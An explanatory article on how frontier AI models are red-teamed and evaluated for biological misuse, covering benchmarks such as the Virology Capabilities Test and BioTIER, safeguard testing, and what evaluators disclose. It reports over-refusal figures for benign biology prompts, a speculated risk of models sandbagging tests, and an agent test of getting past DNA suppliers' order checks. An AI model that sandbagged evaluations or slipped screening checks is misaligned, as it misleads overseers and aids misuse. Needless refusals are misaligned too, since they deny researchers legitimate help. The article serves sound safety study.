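# Biosecurity red-teaming of frontier AI models and the sharing of its datasets, prompts and results

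## What is biosecurity red-teaming of an AI model, and why is its test material sensitive?

Biosecurity red-teaming tests whether an AI model could help someone cause biological harm, and whether safeguards would stop a determined person from getting that help. The term "red team" comes from military exercises, where the red team plays the enemy. In AI, people and, increasingly, programs play the adversary. "Biological misuse evaluation" is a broader term for any test of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm, including question-and-answer tests in which nobody plays an adversary.

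The tests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models do everything from drafting letters to writing software and are not built specifically for biology. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has called it striking that every frontier developer's safety framework includes biological risk, since a general-purpose model raises many other security threats. The usual justification is the scale of the possible harm. Elon Musk's company xAI gave this reason for putting biological weapons ahead of other risks in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

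OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes two main forms of biological misuse. A model might help people with minimal expertise to recreate a biological threat, or it might help highly skilled people to make a weapon. Both groups would still need a laboratory and materials, a barrier that OpenAI considers real but not absolute. Misuse is hard to recognise because an honest researcher may send the same request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. The field calls such knowledge dual-use. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, reported that Anthropic had disrupted five cases between December and August in which people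 used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, and it stressed that intent is difficult to establish.

### Testing what a model can do, and testing what holds it back

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, such as training that makes the model refuse or a separate filter on what users send and what the model writes back. Testers need the safeguards in place to test them, but need a version without them to measure capability, because a model that refuses every question about virology will score zero on a virology test however much virology it has learned. So xAI removed the safeguards from Grok 4 before measuring its biological knowledge. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the laboratory similarly ran its capability tests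 without the safeguards and red-teamed the safeguards separately.

In one recent case, a model's trained refusals weakened sharply while its measured capability barely changed. In October 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models for biological risk, early access to several versions of the model. One had no biological safeguards. Another had its filters switched off but kept its trained refusals, and others had the full set of protections intended for the public. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% on a test of practical virology, where human experts average 21.6%. That was only about three points above the previous model. With the filters off, however, the first version refused only 2.1% of one set of high-risk requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this privately,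 and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full protections had blocked the same requests throughout, so a tester with access only to the public configuration would have missed the weakness. SecureBio thought it still mattered, because an attacker might get past the filters and because a developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

A developer can therefore make two arguments that a model is safe. It can show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, or it can concede that the model has them and show that the safeguards work. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* draws this distinction. The evidence an outsider needs to see depends on which argument the developer makes.

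### Who does the testing

Developers run many of the tests themselves, but few employ enough people who know how biological weapons programmes work. According to OpenAI, most expert red-teamers cannot judge whether an answer about biology is harmful, and most biologists have no practice in breaking a model's defences, so it pairs them up for its most sophisticated exercises. The biologist's judgement matters because an answer that sounds alarming may be useless to an attacker. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) says that harm usually requires many accurate pieces of information strung together, and that biologists and model specialists need more than 100 hours with a model.

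Some of this expertise comes from contractors. Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy, was an early one, and *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) names Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights as others. Many of the world's leading specialists are not U.S. nationals, so export law can apply when an American company works with them.

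Non-profits such as SecureBio also work with developers, but on terms that protect their independence. SecureBio takes payment for some assessments but not others, discloses which, and refuses funding that depends on the findings. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results.

The main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI has also worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on the use of AI in laboratory settings. Staff from leading developers meet with outside scientists in the *AI-Bio Workstream* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to agree on threats and tests.

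University researchers sometimes supply material for these tests, so developers receive sensitive or confidential material as well as sharing it. For one evaluation of GPT-6.2, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model predict whether each experiment would support its hypothesis, according to a passage of OpenAI's report reproduced in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026).

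### Four kinds of test material

An evaluation uses or produces datasets, prompts, outputs and results. All four can be sensitive, for different reasons.

A dataset is a collection of questions or tasks, usually with correct answers or a scoring guide. The scoring guide can be more dangerous than the questions because it sets out what a complete answer contains. When OpenAI published an early human study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), it withheld the list of tasks and the full scoring guide. Datasets also lose their value if they leak. If the questions get into a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model's score will rise whether or not its ability has. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some tasks private and comparing a model's performance on them with its performance on the rest. It also gives developers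 summary scores so that they cannot tune a model to particular questions.

Prompts are the instructions and questions that a tester gives the model. A single prompt may look innocuous, but a well-designed set follows a threat model, which describes who might attempt an attack, what steps they would take, and where they would get stuck. A careful reader could work out the threat model from the prompts. Google DeepMind declined to publish the threat models behind its tests for this reason. A prompt that defeats a safeguard is also sensitive because anyone who obtains it can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness.

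The tester does not know beforehand what the model's outputs, the text it produces in reply, will contain. A model without safeguards may answer a hazardous question with nonsense or with accurate instructions, and it takes an expert to tell which. Until an expert has checked, it is safest to treat the whole transcript as dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a model trained on public text can do more than repeat it, because the model can combine public facts into something that no single source contains.

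Results can be sensitive too, although they are mostly percentages and seem the most harmless of the four. If a result names a capable model with poor safeguards, a malicious reader learns which model to try. In its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum recommends that reports normally identify the models tested but avoid drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable ones. It also recommends that evaluators hold back an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it. SecureBio followed that order with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the version with the 2.1% refusal rate was obsolete by the time the public could read about the result.

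### Information hazards and attention hazards

Arguments over what to release often refer to information hazards and attention hazards. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. An attention hazard is the risk that publicity will point people to a dangerous possibility, even if it tells them nothing new.

Suppose a few botanists know where a rare orchid grows and keep the site to themselves. Publishing the coordinates creates an information hazard, because collectors can then dig the plants up. If the coordinates have instead sat for decades in a public catalogue that nobody reads, a magazine article about the prices collectors pay for the orchid creates an attention hazard, because it sends people to the catalogue even without giving the coordinates.

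The difference matters because much dangerous biology is already public. OpenAI found more of it online than it had expected. Keeping test material secret still seems useful, because a dataset that experts have checked and organized saves a reader the work of finding and verifying each piece, which may be the hard part. But the finding does weaken the case for withholding material that only repeats a textbook. For such material, the concern has to be that releasing it would draw attention to dangerous information.

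Sharing also has benefits to weigh against both hazards. Other researchers need to know how a test worked to repeat it and find its faults, and developers need a description of a weakness to repair it. The public has reason to ask for detail too. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), says that transparency about what the tests cover and how the results inform decisions is crucial to trust in AI development. The Forum accepts all this and proposes a compromise, sorting information by how widely it should be shared. However, its members are the developers, who also have commercial reasons for discretion. The Forum cites both proprietary concerns and misuse as reasons to keep training data private, and an outsider reading a redacted page cannot easily tell which applied.

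This conflict also affects how the tests are designed. Each study with human participants gives a new group of people some knowledge of biological threats. OpenAI gave this, along with cost and time, as a reason for limiting its 2024 study to 100 participants. It also based each task on a different organism and process so that nobody could combine the answers into one complete method. Both precautions were sensible, but with so few participants the study could detect only very large effects.

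### History: 2023 to mid-2025

Organised biosecurity red-teaming of AI models began in 2023. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a US Senate forum that his company had been red-teaming models and building evaluations for their developers since February of that year. In July, Anthropic reported on its own project, days after joining voluntary commitments at the White House that included outside security testing. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months working with a Claude model through a secure interface without the usual monitoring. They found that the model sometimes produced expert-level knowledge, though not often in most areas, and that larger models did better. Anthropic judged the added risk small at the time but thought it might become real within two to three years. It called the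 details highly sensitive, briefed governments and other laboratories privately, and asked for new, impartial organisations that could test models and keep secrets.

OpenAI's study followed in January 2024. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet plus GPT-4. Participants answered written research tasks designed by Gryphon Scientific. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. It summed up the effect as "at most a mild uplift", where uplift means the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from other sources. The two gains are not directly comparable because the experts used a special version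 of the model that did not refuse requests, while the students used the ordinary one.

Readers could easily find this more reassuring than the study justifies. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that OpenAI's conclusion, like a similar one from the research organisation RAND, might overstate the results. OpenAI itself pointed out that significance tests guard against false alarms, but that a missed danger could do far more harm in this field. The study also involved no laboratory work. It measured access to information, which does not show whether someone could succeed in a laboratory.

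Developers changed their public position in mid-2025. Bloomfield and colleagues date the change to between June and August, and say that all four leading American developers disclosed biological expertise in their models that often exceeded that of human experts. The companies' headline judgements were more varied, and the first came in May. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, although Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed them. In July, OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* presents this as a precaution taken without definitive evidence. On 1 August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early alert threshold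 and needed further study.

Only xAI's main claim directly compared its model with people. Later in August, it wrote that Grok 4's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines", citing scores of 60% and 71% for two versions of the model on virology questions where experts scored 22.1%. It added that a high score shows greater capability and not necessarily greater risk. The other three companies had acted because they could no longer rule out the danger, but they did not claim to have demonstrated it.

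By late 2026 the claims are stronger. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant uplift. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability. Both companies rely on filters to keep that capability from the general public. As of August, Anthropic was still diverting Fable 5 users' questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model.

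## How is a biological misuse evaluation run?

An evaluation starts with a threat model and ends with a decision about whether to release the model. Almost every step in between produces a document or data file that somebody will later want to share or keep secret.

### Choosing a threat model and a threshold

Developers, usually with help from biosecurity specialists, first decide whose misuse worries them and where a model could help that person. The written threat model that results is the first sensitive document the evaluation creates. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of biological evaluations splits an attack into six stages. The attacker comes up with an idea, designs the agent, acquires materials, builds the weapon, releases it, and may then try to amplify the effect, for example by manipulating the public's response. A model may do well on questions from one stage and badly on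 those from another, so the choice of stages affects what the final score means.

The developer also sets a threshold, a level of capability at which it will test further or add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds compared the published frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that their thresholds differ only slightly. All six are based on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". Basing the threshold on capability is a compromise between two alternatives. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, while a numerical level of risk is more directly relevant but very hard to estimate.

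The companies all use the word "significant", but none of them defines it, so each has to use its own judgement. They also use different baselines. In the frameworks of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available. If the baseline keeps moving, each new model is compared with models already released and may seem to add little, even while the total help available to an attacker grows. A fixed year avoids that problem, but the Forum thinks it may be too inflexible in the long run.

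Several companies have a second, higher threshold for more skilled attackers. OpenAI's "High" level concerns novices making known threats. A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and engineer a dangerous agent without human help. Anthropic currently has a similar pair of thresholds. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 as meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. Anyone comparing verdicts from different dates has to check the definitions first, because they change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its changes.

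### Four methods

The next step is to write the tasks. The Frontier Model Forum recognises benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies as the three main methods. It counts multi-step agent tasks as benchmarks, although they work quite differently from a list of questions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Specialists write the questions and answer key once, and software can then test any number of models, so benchmarks are easy to repeat and good for comparing models. Of the 18 public evaluations from 2023 and 2024 that the Forum lists, 12 used a benchmark, six used red-teaming and six used a controlled study, and some used two methods. A benchmark can show that a model has certain knowledge, but not that a person with bad intentions and little training would ask the right questions or be able to use the answers.

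In expert red-teaming, specialists talk to the model and follow up on its answers, so they can find things that a prepared question set would miss. When SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, three of its scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models. In one exchange, the model received a set of samples and a research aim, and proposed experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study that had not yet been published. Another team might not get the same result, because so much depends on the person questioning the model. The 22 hours were also far fewer than the 100 or more that Anthropic thought necessary in 2023.

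In agent tasks, the model works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a programming environment and web search. In ReproBAIT, which UK AISI built with SecureBio, the agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool, such as a program that predicts protein structures, from limited information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that the test was built because some developers withhold part of a tool's method or data to limit misuse, which protects much less if an agent can reconstruct what is missing. SecureBio's two other sets of agent tasks are ABC-Bench, which includes writing code for a liquid-handling laboratory robot, and ABLE, which covers nine tasks in designing a protein.

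These tests show whether a model can carry out, on a computer, work that it can describe. Failures are harder to interpret than successes. On ABC-Bench, GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology but sometimes submitted programs with the wrong indentation. Such mistakes lower the score but don't reveal a gap in biological knowledge, and the next version of the model may not make them.

Of the four methods, only an uplift trial measures how people perform. It compares people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary resources. The task can be on paper, as in OpenAI's 2024 study, or in a laboratory. The Forum considers these trials well suited to testing whether a model helps non-experts solve practical problems, which is close to the criterion in its shared threshold.

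The drawback of laboratory trials is that they take a long time. Active Site ran one with novices in 2025, and the participants' conversations with the models became test material. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed those transcripts, but it was published in November 2026, when newer models already gave more accurate advice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and the card for GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than eleven weeks later. A trial of the first model would probably not have finished before the second replaced it.

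### An example: the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is probably the most common benchmark in developers' reports on biology. SecureBio and the non-profit Center for AI Safety published it in 2025. They developed its 322 questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and may ask what went wrong. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test was meant to measure tacit knowledge, which researchers pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations and rarely find in textbooks.

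The test covers virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. A high score is therefore evidence that a model has skills close to the dangerous ones, and readers have to judge for themselves whether it has the dangerous ones too.

The questions are multiple choice, but the model gets no credit unless it selects every correct answer. Guessing is almost useless, because a question with five statements has 31 possible selections if any combination of them could be right. This scoring rule also helps explain why the experts' scores look so low. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. SecureBio's charts now show an expert baseline of 21.6%.

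*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each benchmark ten times. The best score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) rose more than fourfold over that period. On the full test, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model in SecureBio's tests to beat all the experts, and GPT-5.5 was the second, with 52.0%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, and Claude Opus 5.5 was close to it at the top of SecureBio's chart.

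These figures are all for the full test, and developers' own scores are not always comparable with them. xAI's scores of 60% and 71% for Grok 4 in August 2025 came from questions with the same expert baseline. Yet eight months later, SecureBio called GPT-5.5's 52.0% the highest score it had measured for any leading model. Developers use variations of the test, and a text-only version or a model with extra tools could produce a gap of that size. Comparing scores from a single evaluator is a safer way to follow a trend.

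GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a second version of the test that SecureBio made more resistant to shortcuts, such as exploiting clues in how the questions are written. The shortcuts removed from the first version therefore probably don't account for much of the model's score. A better reason for caution is that the test is becoming less informative. The threshold concerns what a novice could do with a model's help, and once a model has beaten every expert, another ten points on the VCT is hardly relevant to that.

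### Access, grading and the human comparison

The developer decides which version of the model an outside evaluator gets, and for how long. A capability test calls for a version without safeguards, but outside evaluators do not always get one. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the external filters switched off. But the model still had its trained refusals, and on most of the ABLE tasks it refused so often that the remaining runs supported no firm conclusion about what it could do.

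SecureBio had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. It received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. The public release followed on 17 November. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of the methods. The 18 days between access and the final report were more than twice what SecureBio had for GPT-5.5, but a problem found late would still have left very little time to fix it before release.

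A model can answer the same question differently each time, so SecureBio generally runs each test at least ten times and averages the results. Each run also produces a transcript. Software can mark multiple-choice answers, but written answers need a scoring guide. The guide for World-Class Biology, a set of 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, lists points that an answer must contain and others that it must not.

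Refusals can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is, so SecureBio also reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which leave out refused questions. These scores can instead make a model look more capable than it is. On SecureBio's test of work with especially worrying human pathogens, the older Claude Opus 4 had a higher refusal-corrected score than GPT-5.5, but it refused more than 90% of the test's questions, and those it answered may well have been easier.

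Runs in which a model refuses and then helps anyway are also difficult to score. In some ABLE runs, GPT-5.5 declined the task, offered a harmless alternative, and then produced work that met many of the original criteria. A refusal-corrected score excludes these runs, although they contain some of the most useful evidence about what the model can do.

Evaluators compare the model's results with those of experts, and they need to interpret both with equal care. SecureBio often gives each expert only part of a test. On World-Class Biology, only one expert outscored GPT-5.5, and that person had answered just two questions. Experts are also the wrong comparison for a threshold about novices. Beating them shows that a model has knowledge a novice lacks, but the evaluator still has to argue that the model would successfully convey that knowledge to the user.

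### The biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, groups its biology tests into those used to assess the High threshold, those used to assess the Critical threshold, and additional ones for information. OpenAI's routine tests cover both laboratory know-how and prediction. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from the month before, lists tests of protocols, troubleshooting and virology alongside others on tasks such as predicting how a protein will function.

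The scores behind OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra were almost the same as the previous model's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found slightly worse results than before on the tests for High and a small net gain on those for Critical. SecureBio's results were also mixed. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model improved modestly on the human pathogen test and the VCT but did worse on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. On ReproBAIT, the version without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task. A score above 100% means that the agent's copy beat the published baseline. On a test of whether an agent can get past DNA suppliers' order checks, it scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for its predecessor.

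Mowshowitz suspects that sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, might also explain the flat scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz raises sandbagging as a general worry and points to no sign of it in the biology results. If it did happen, every capability score here would be a lower bound on what the model can do.

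OpenAI also ran some newer tests that it calls exploratory, and Turner reproduces its descriptions of them. In one, Bio-Probe, the model predicts the 21 unpublished results from seven academics and gives its predictions as probabilities. The academics ran the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not shared the results publicly, so the model should not have been able to learn the answers in training. The Forum had already named predicting unpublished experiments as one sign that a model might be near the threshold. The test's weakness is its small number of experiments, because chance alone could shift the score by about 20 percentage points in either direction if each gave a single right-or-wrong answer.

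In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent and implement a new method for a prediction problem in computational biology, in areas such as enzyme function and protein stability. OpenAI checks the method's accuracy on results the model has not seen, and grades its novelty separately. Without separate grades, a model could do well by copying a standard method or by proposing an original one that does not work. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could open up unanticipated routes to harm that are missing from threat models. The test is a fairly distant proxy for misuse risk, since the ability to improve predictions of protein stability is useful mainly to honest scientists.

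Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, tested how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone in simulation. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms and design a two-stage check of its own results, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It planned the experiment, operated instruments, handled samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, with no guidance once a run began. The test comes close to the second half of OpenAI's Critical definition, which describes a model that completes the engineering work without people. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few attackers would have, and OpenAI had not yet worked out what result should cause concern.

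For the last exercise, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to search for new biological threat ideas, using a version of the model without safeguards in a secure environment. The experts kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate someone without specialist knowledge at an early stage. OpenAI withheld the findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful insights. It released only the experts' overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is reassuring about users without specialist knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about a trained biologist who knows how to press a model for more, the kind of user described in the first half of the Critical definition.

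### The release decision, and how other developers' reports compare

The developer makes the final decision based on the combined evidence. The Forum advises against relying on any single test and admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both treated their best models as able to help with known weapons, judged that they fell short of the threshold for new weapons, and released them to the public with strong safeguards.

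Anthropic bases its judgement on new weapons partly on comparison with earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This is a sensible way to assess models released three weeks apart, but any mistake about the first carries over to the second. Anthropic held its view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The decision also covers who gets which version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from 9 November, describes one underlying model in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

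OpenAI's biology testing has more visible outside involvement than Anthropic's. SecureBio published its own account with dates and model versions, and OpenAI named Sequitur Research, though it did not name the two pandemic scientists when it described the idea-generation exercise. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic credits the evaluation group METR with outside tests of how well the model does AI research, but gives the biological verdict without naming an outside tester. Anthropic may still have used one, since outside testing need not appear in a public summary. AISI, for example, says it shares its findings on chemical and biological risk directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments.

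*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and o3 against the STREAM standard. All three gave results on some variation of the VCT. Only Google included confidence intervals, which show how much a score might vary by chance. However, it left out the human baseline that the other two companies gave, so a reader can't tell that a score of 40% on this test would be far better than an expert's. None of the reports met seven of the standard's criteria, and none included an example of a benchmark question.

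## How are a model's safeguards tested, and what happens to the findings?

Once a developer concedes that its model could help someone make a known biological weapon, the case for releasing the model depends on the safeguards. To test them, an evaluator has to check how the whole system handles a request, and the system includes much more than the model.

### Layers of protection, and two ways to fail

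Developers combine several safeguards because each has known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection that runs after the conversation. The classifiers, or filters, are usually smaller AI models. Detection after the conversation can find patterns across many messages, such as repeated probing for sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum also counts identity checks as a safeguard, because people may be less willing to misuse a model when the developer knows who they are.

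OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. An evaluator who tests only from an unflagged account will not see these additional refusals.

A safeguard can fail by letting a dangerous request through or by blocking legitimate biology. A stricter filter lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more legitimate ones, unless it also gets better at telling them apart. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology, including a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. It then rewrote the rules the filter learns from, defined benign uses in more detail, and retrained the filter. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology conversations to a weaker model.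 Anthropic said the filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but did not say how many the filter missed.

Outsiders need to know both how often safeguards let harmful prompts through and how often they block benign ones. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, Sudarshan and Righetti (2026) found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. They recommend that developers report results on shared benchmarks, including how often their safeguards block benign prompts. Two benchmarks published the following month measure both kinds of error.

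### BioTIER

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureBio's benchmark of 542 prompts, written by hand by 15 specialists with doctorates and sorted into three tiers. "Catastrophe Avoidance" has 249 prompts on a narrow set of the most dangerous topics. "Biomedical DURC" (dual-use research of concern) has 149 on work that has legitimate uses but also notable potential for misuse. "Related Biology" has 144 harmless prompts, though many ask general questions about risky subjects.

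A model's refuse score is the share of the 398 prompts in the two upper tiers that it declines. Its permit score is the share of the harmless prompts that it answers. Higher is better on both, and a model that refused everything would have a refuse score of 100% and a permit score of 0%. SecureBio puts each prompt to the model ten times, without tools or follow-up questions. A request blocked by a filter counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models vote on whether the reply contains the substance of what the user asked for. A reply that contains it counts as an answer even if it includes warnings, and a reply that offers only vague generalities counts as a refusal.

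Across 52 models from ten developers, refuse scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Permit scores were much closer together, and most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest permit score, at 76.3%. Its unnecessary refusals clustered on topics close to the boundary, so a student with an ordinary biology question would seldom have been refused. The open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, all had refuse scores below 50%.

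Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one theme in the upper tiers, and that theme accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models did not refuse. SecureBio withheld the theme's name but provides the benchmark on request to developers and to organisations with a record in AI safety research, so those who could fix the weakness can find out what the theme is.

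Marshall and colleagues also found that a malicious user would gain very little by trying several models, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts and five more models raised the total only to 388. About 60% of the prompts got an answer from at least one of four leading closed models retested in July. This weakens the protection that any single strict developer can offer. But the benchmark does not check whether an answer is correct or useful, and an older model that answers freely may answer badly. The prompts are also plain, single requests with no attempt to get around the safeguards, so a high refuse score does not measure how the system would cope with a determined adversary.

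### Scores that change after release

While preparing the paper, SecureBio repeated the test on those four closed models with the same prompts and grading. It later began testing a wider range of models regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives the first results. The largest changes so far are below, along with the one model in the original group whose results held steady.

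| Model | Score | Earlier run | Later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Refuse | 45.5% (May 2026) | 73.5% (July) |
| GPT-5.5 | Refuse | 67.2% (May) | 52.3% (July) |
| Grok 4.20 | Refuse | 80.2% (May) | 68.0% (July) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Refuse | 94.9% (May) | 95.0% (July) |
| Grok 4.7 | Refuse | 88.5% (early October) | about 80% (early November) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Permit | 37.3% (29 October) | 56.7% (5 November) |

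In May, every refusal by Gemini 3.1 Pro came from the model itself, but by July almost all came from a filter, which suggests that Google had added or tightened one. The model's permit score changed by no more than about two percentage points, so the stricter setting had very little effect on legitimate users, at least on these prompts.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, improved. At the end of October it refused nearly two-thirds of the harmless prompts, and a week later fewer than half, while its refuse score stayed near 99%. That fits Anthropic's statement in November that it had continued to reduce its filters' false alarms. Grok 4.7's decline also came from its filters. A developer can adjust a filter at any time without releasing a new model, so a safeguard score in a release report may be out of date within weeks. The loosened filters on Grok would have gone unnoticed if nobody outside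 the company had repeated the test.

### BioSecBench-Refusal

BioTIER's hazardous prompts are direct requests for dangerous information. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent notices a hazard that it can find only by analysing the biology. Fourteen specialists wrote 46 fictional "red-team" tasks of this kind. The benchmark also includes 61 "routine" tasks adapted from published research, such as designing small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms.

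The study covered 16 configurations, each combining a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI with agent software that lets it read files and run tools. Each configuration attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the tasks with concealed hazards and from 7% to 74% on the routine ones. Claude Opus models refused most often on both, including Opus 4.8, which declined about 95% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. Even the most cautious models therefore miss many concealed hazards.

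Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The test's design partly explains this, because the specialists chose routine tasks with alarming vocabulary and wrote the hazardous tasks to look ordinary. A developer might also reasonably want a model to refuse some of the routine tasks, which Wintermute and colleagues describe as dual-use work that academic journals have accepted. The firmer finding is that the two refusal rates rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.91 across configurations. The configurations that refused more of the hazardous tasks did so mainly by refusing more of everything.

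Most of the refusals came from the companies' filters. With GPT-5.5, for instance, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. When a filter stops a run, it is impossible to tell what the model would have done. The filters stopped so many runs that Wintermute and colleagues could draw only preliminary conclusions about the models' own judgement.

Wintermute and colleagues also tried a second format, in which the agent decided whether a task should go ahead but did not carry it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok models rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards in this format, compared with 13% when they received the same tasks as ordinary requests. The researchers see promise in letting agents reason about risk. However, GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, five times the share it had declined before. Asking a model to look for danger may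 make it reject more tasks of both kinds, and only a larger set of unblocked runs could show whether it gets better at telling hazardous tasks from routine ones.

### Why evaluators need special access

An evaluator with an ordinary account mostly tests the filter, so SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model without safeguards as well as the public configuration.

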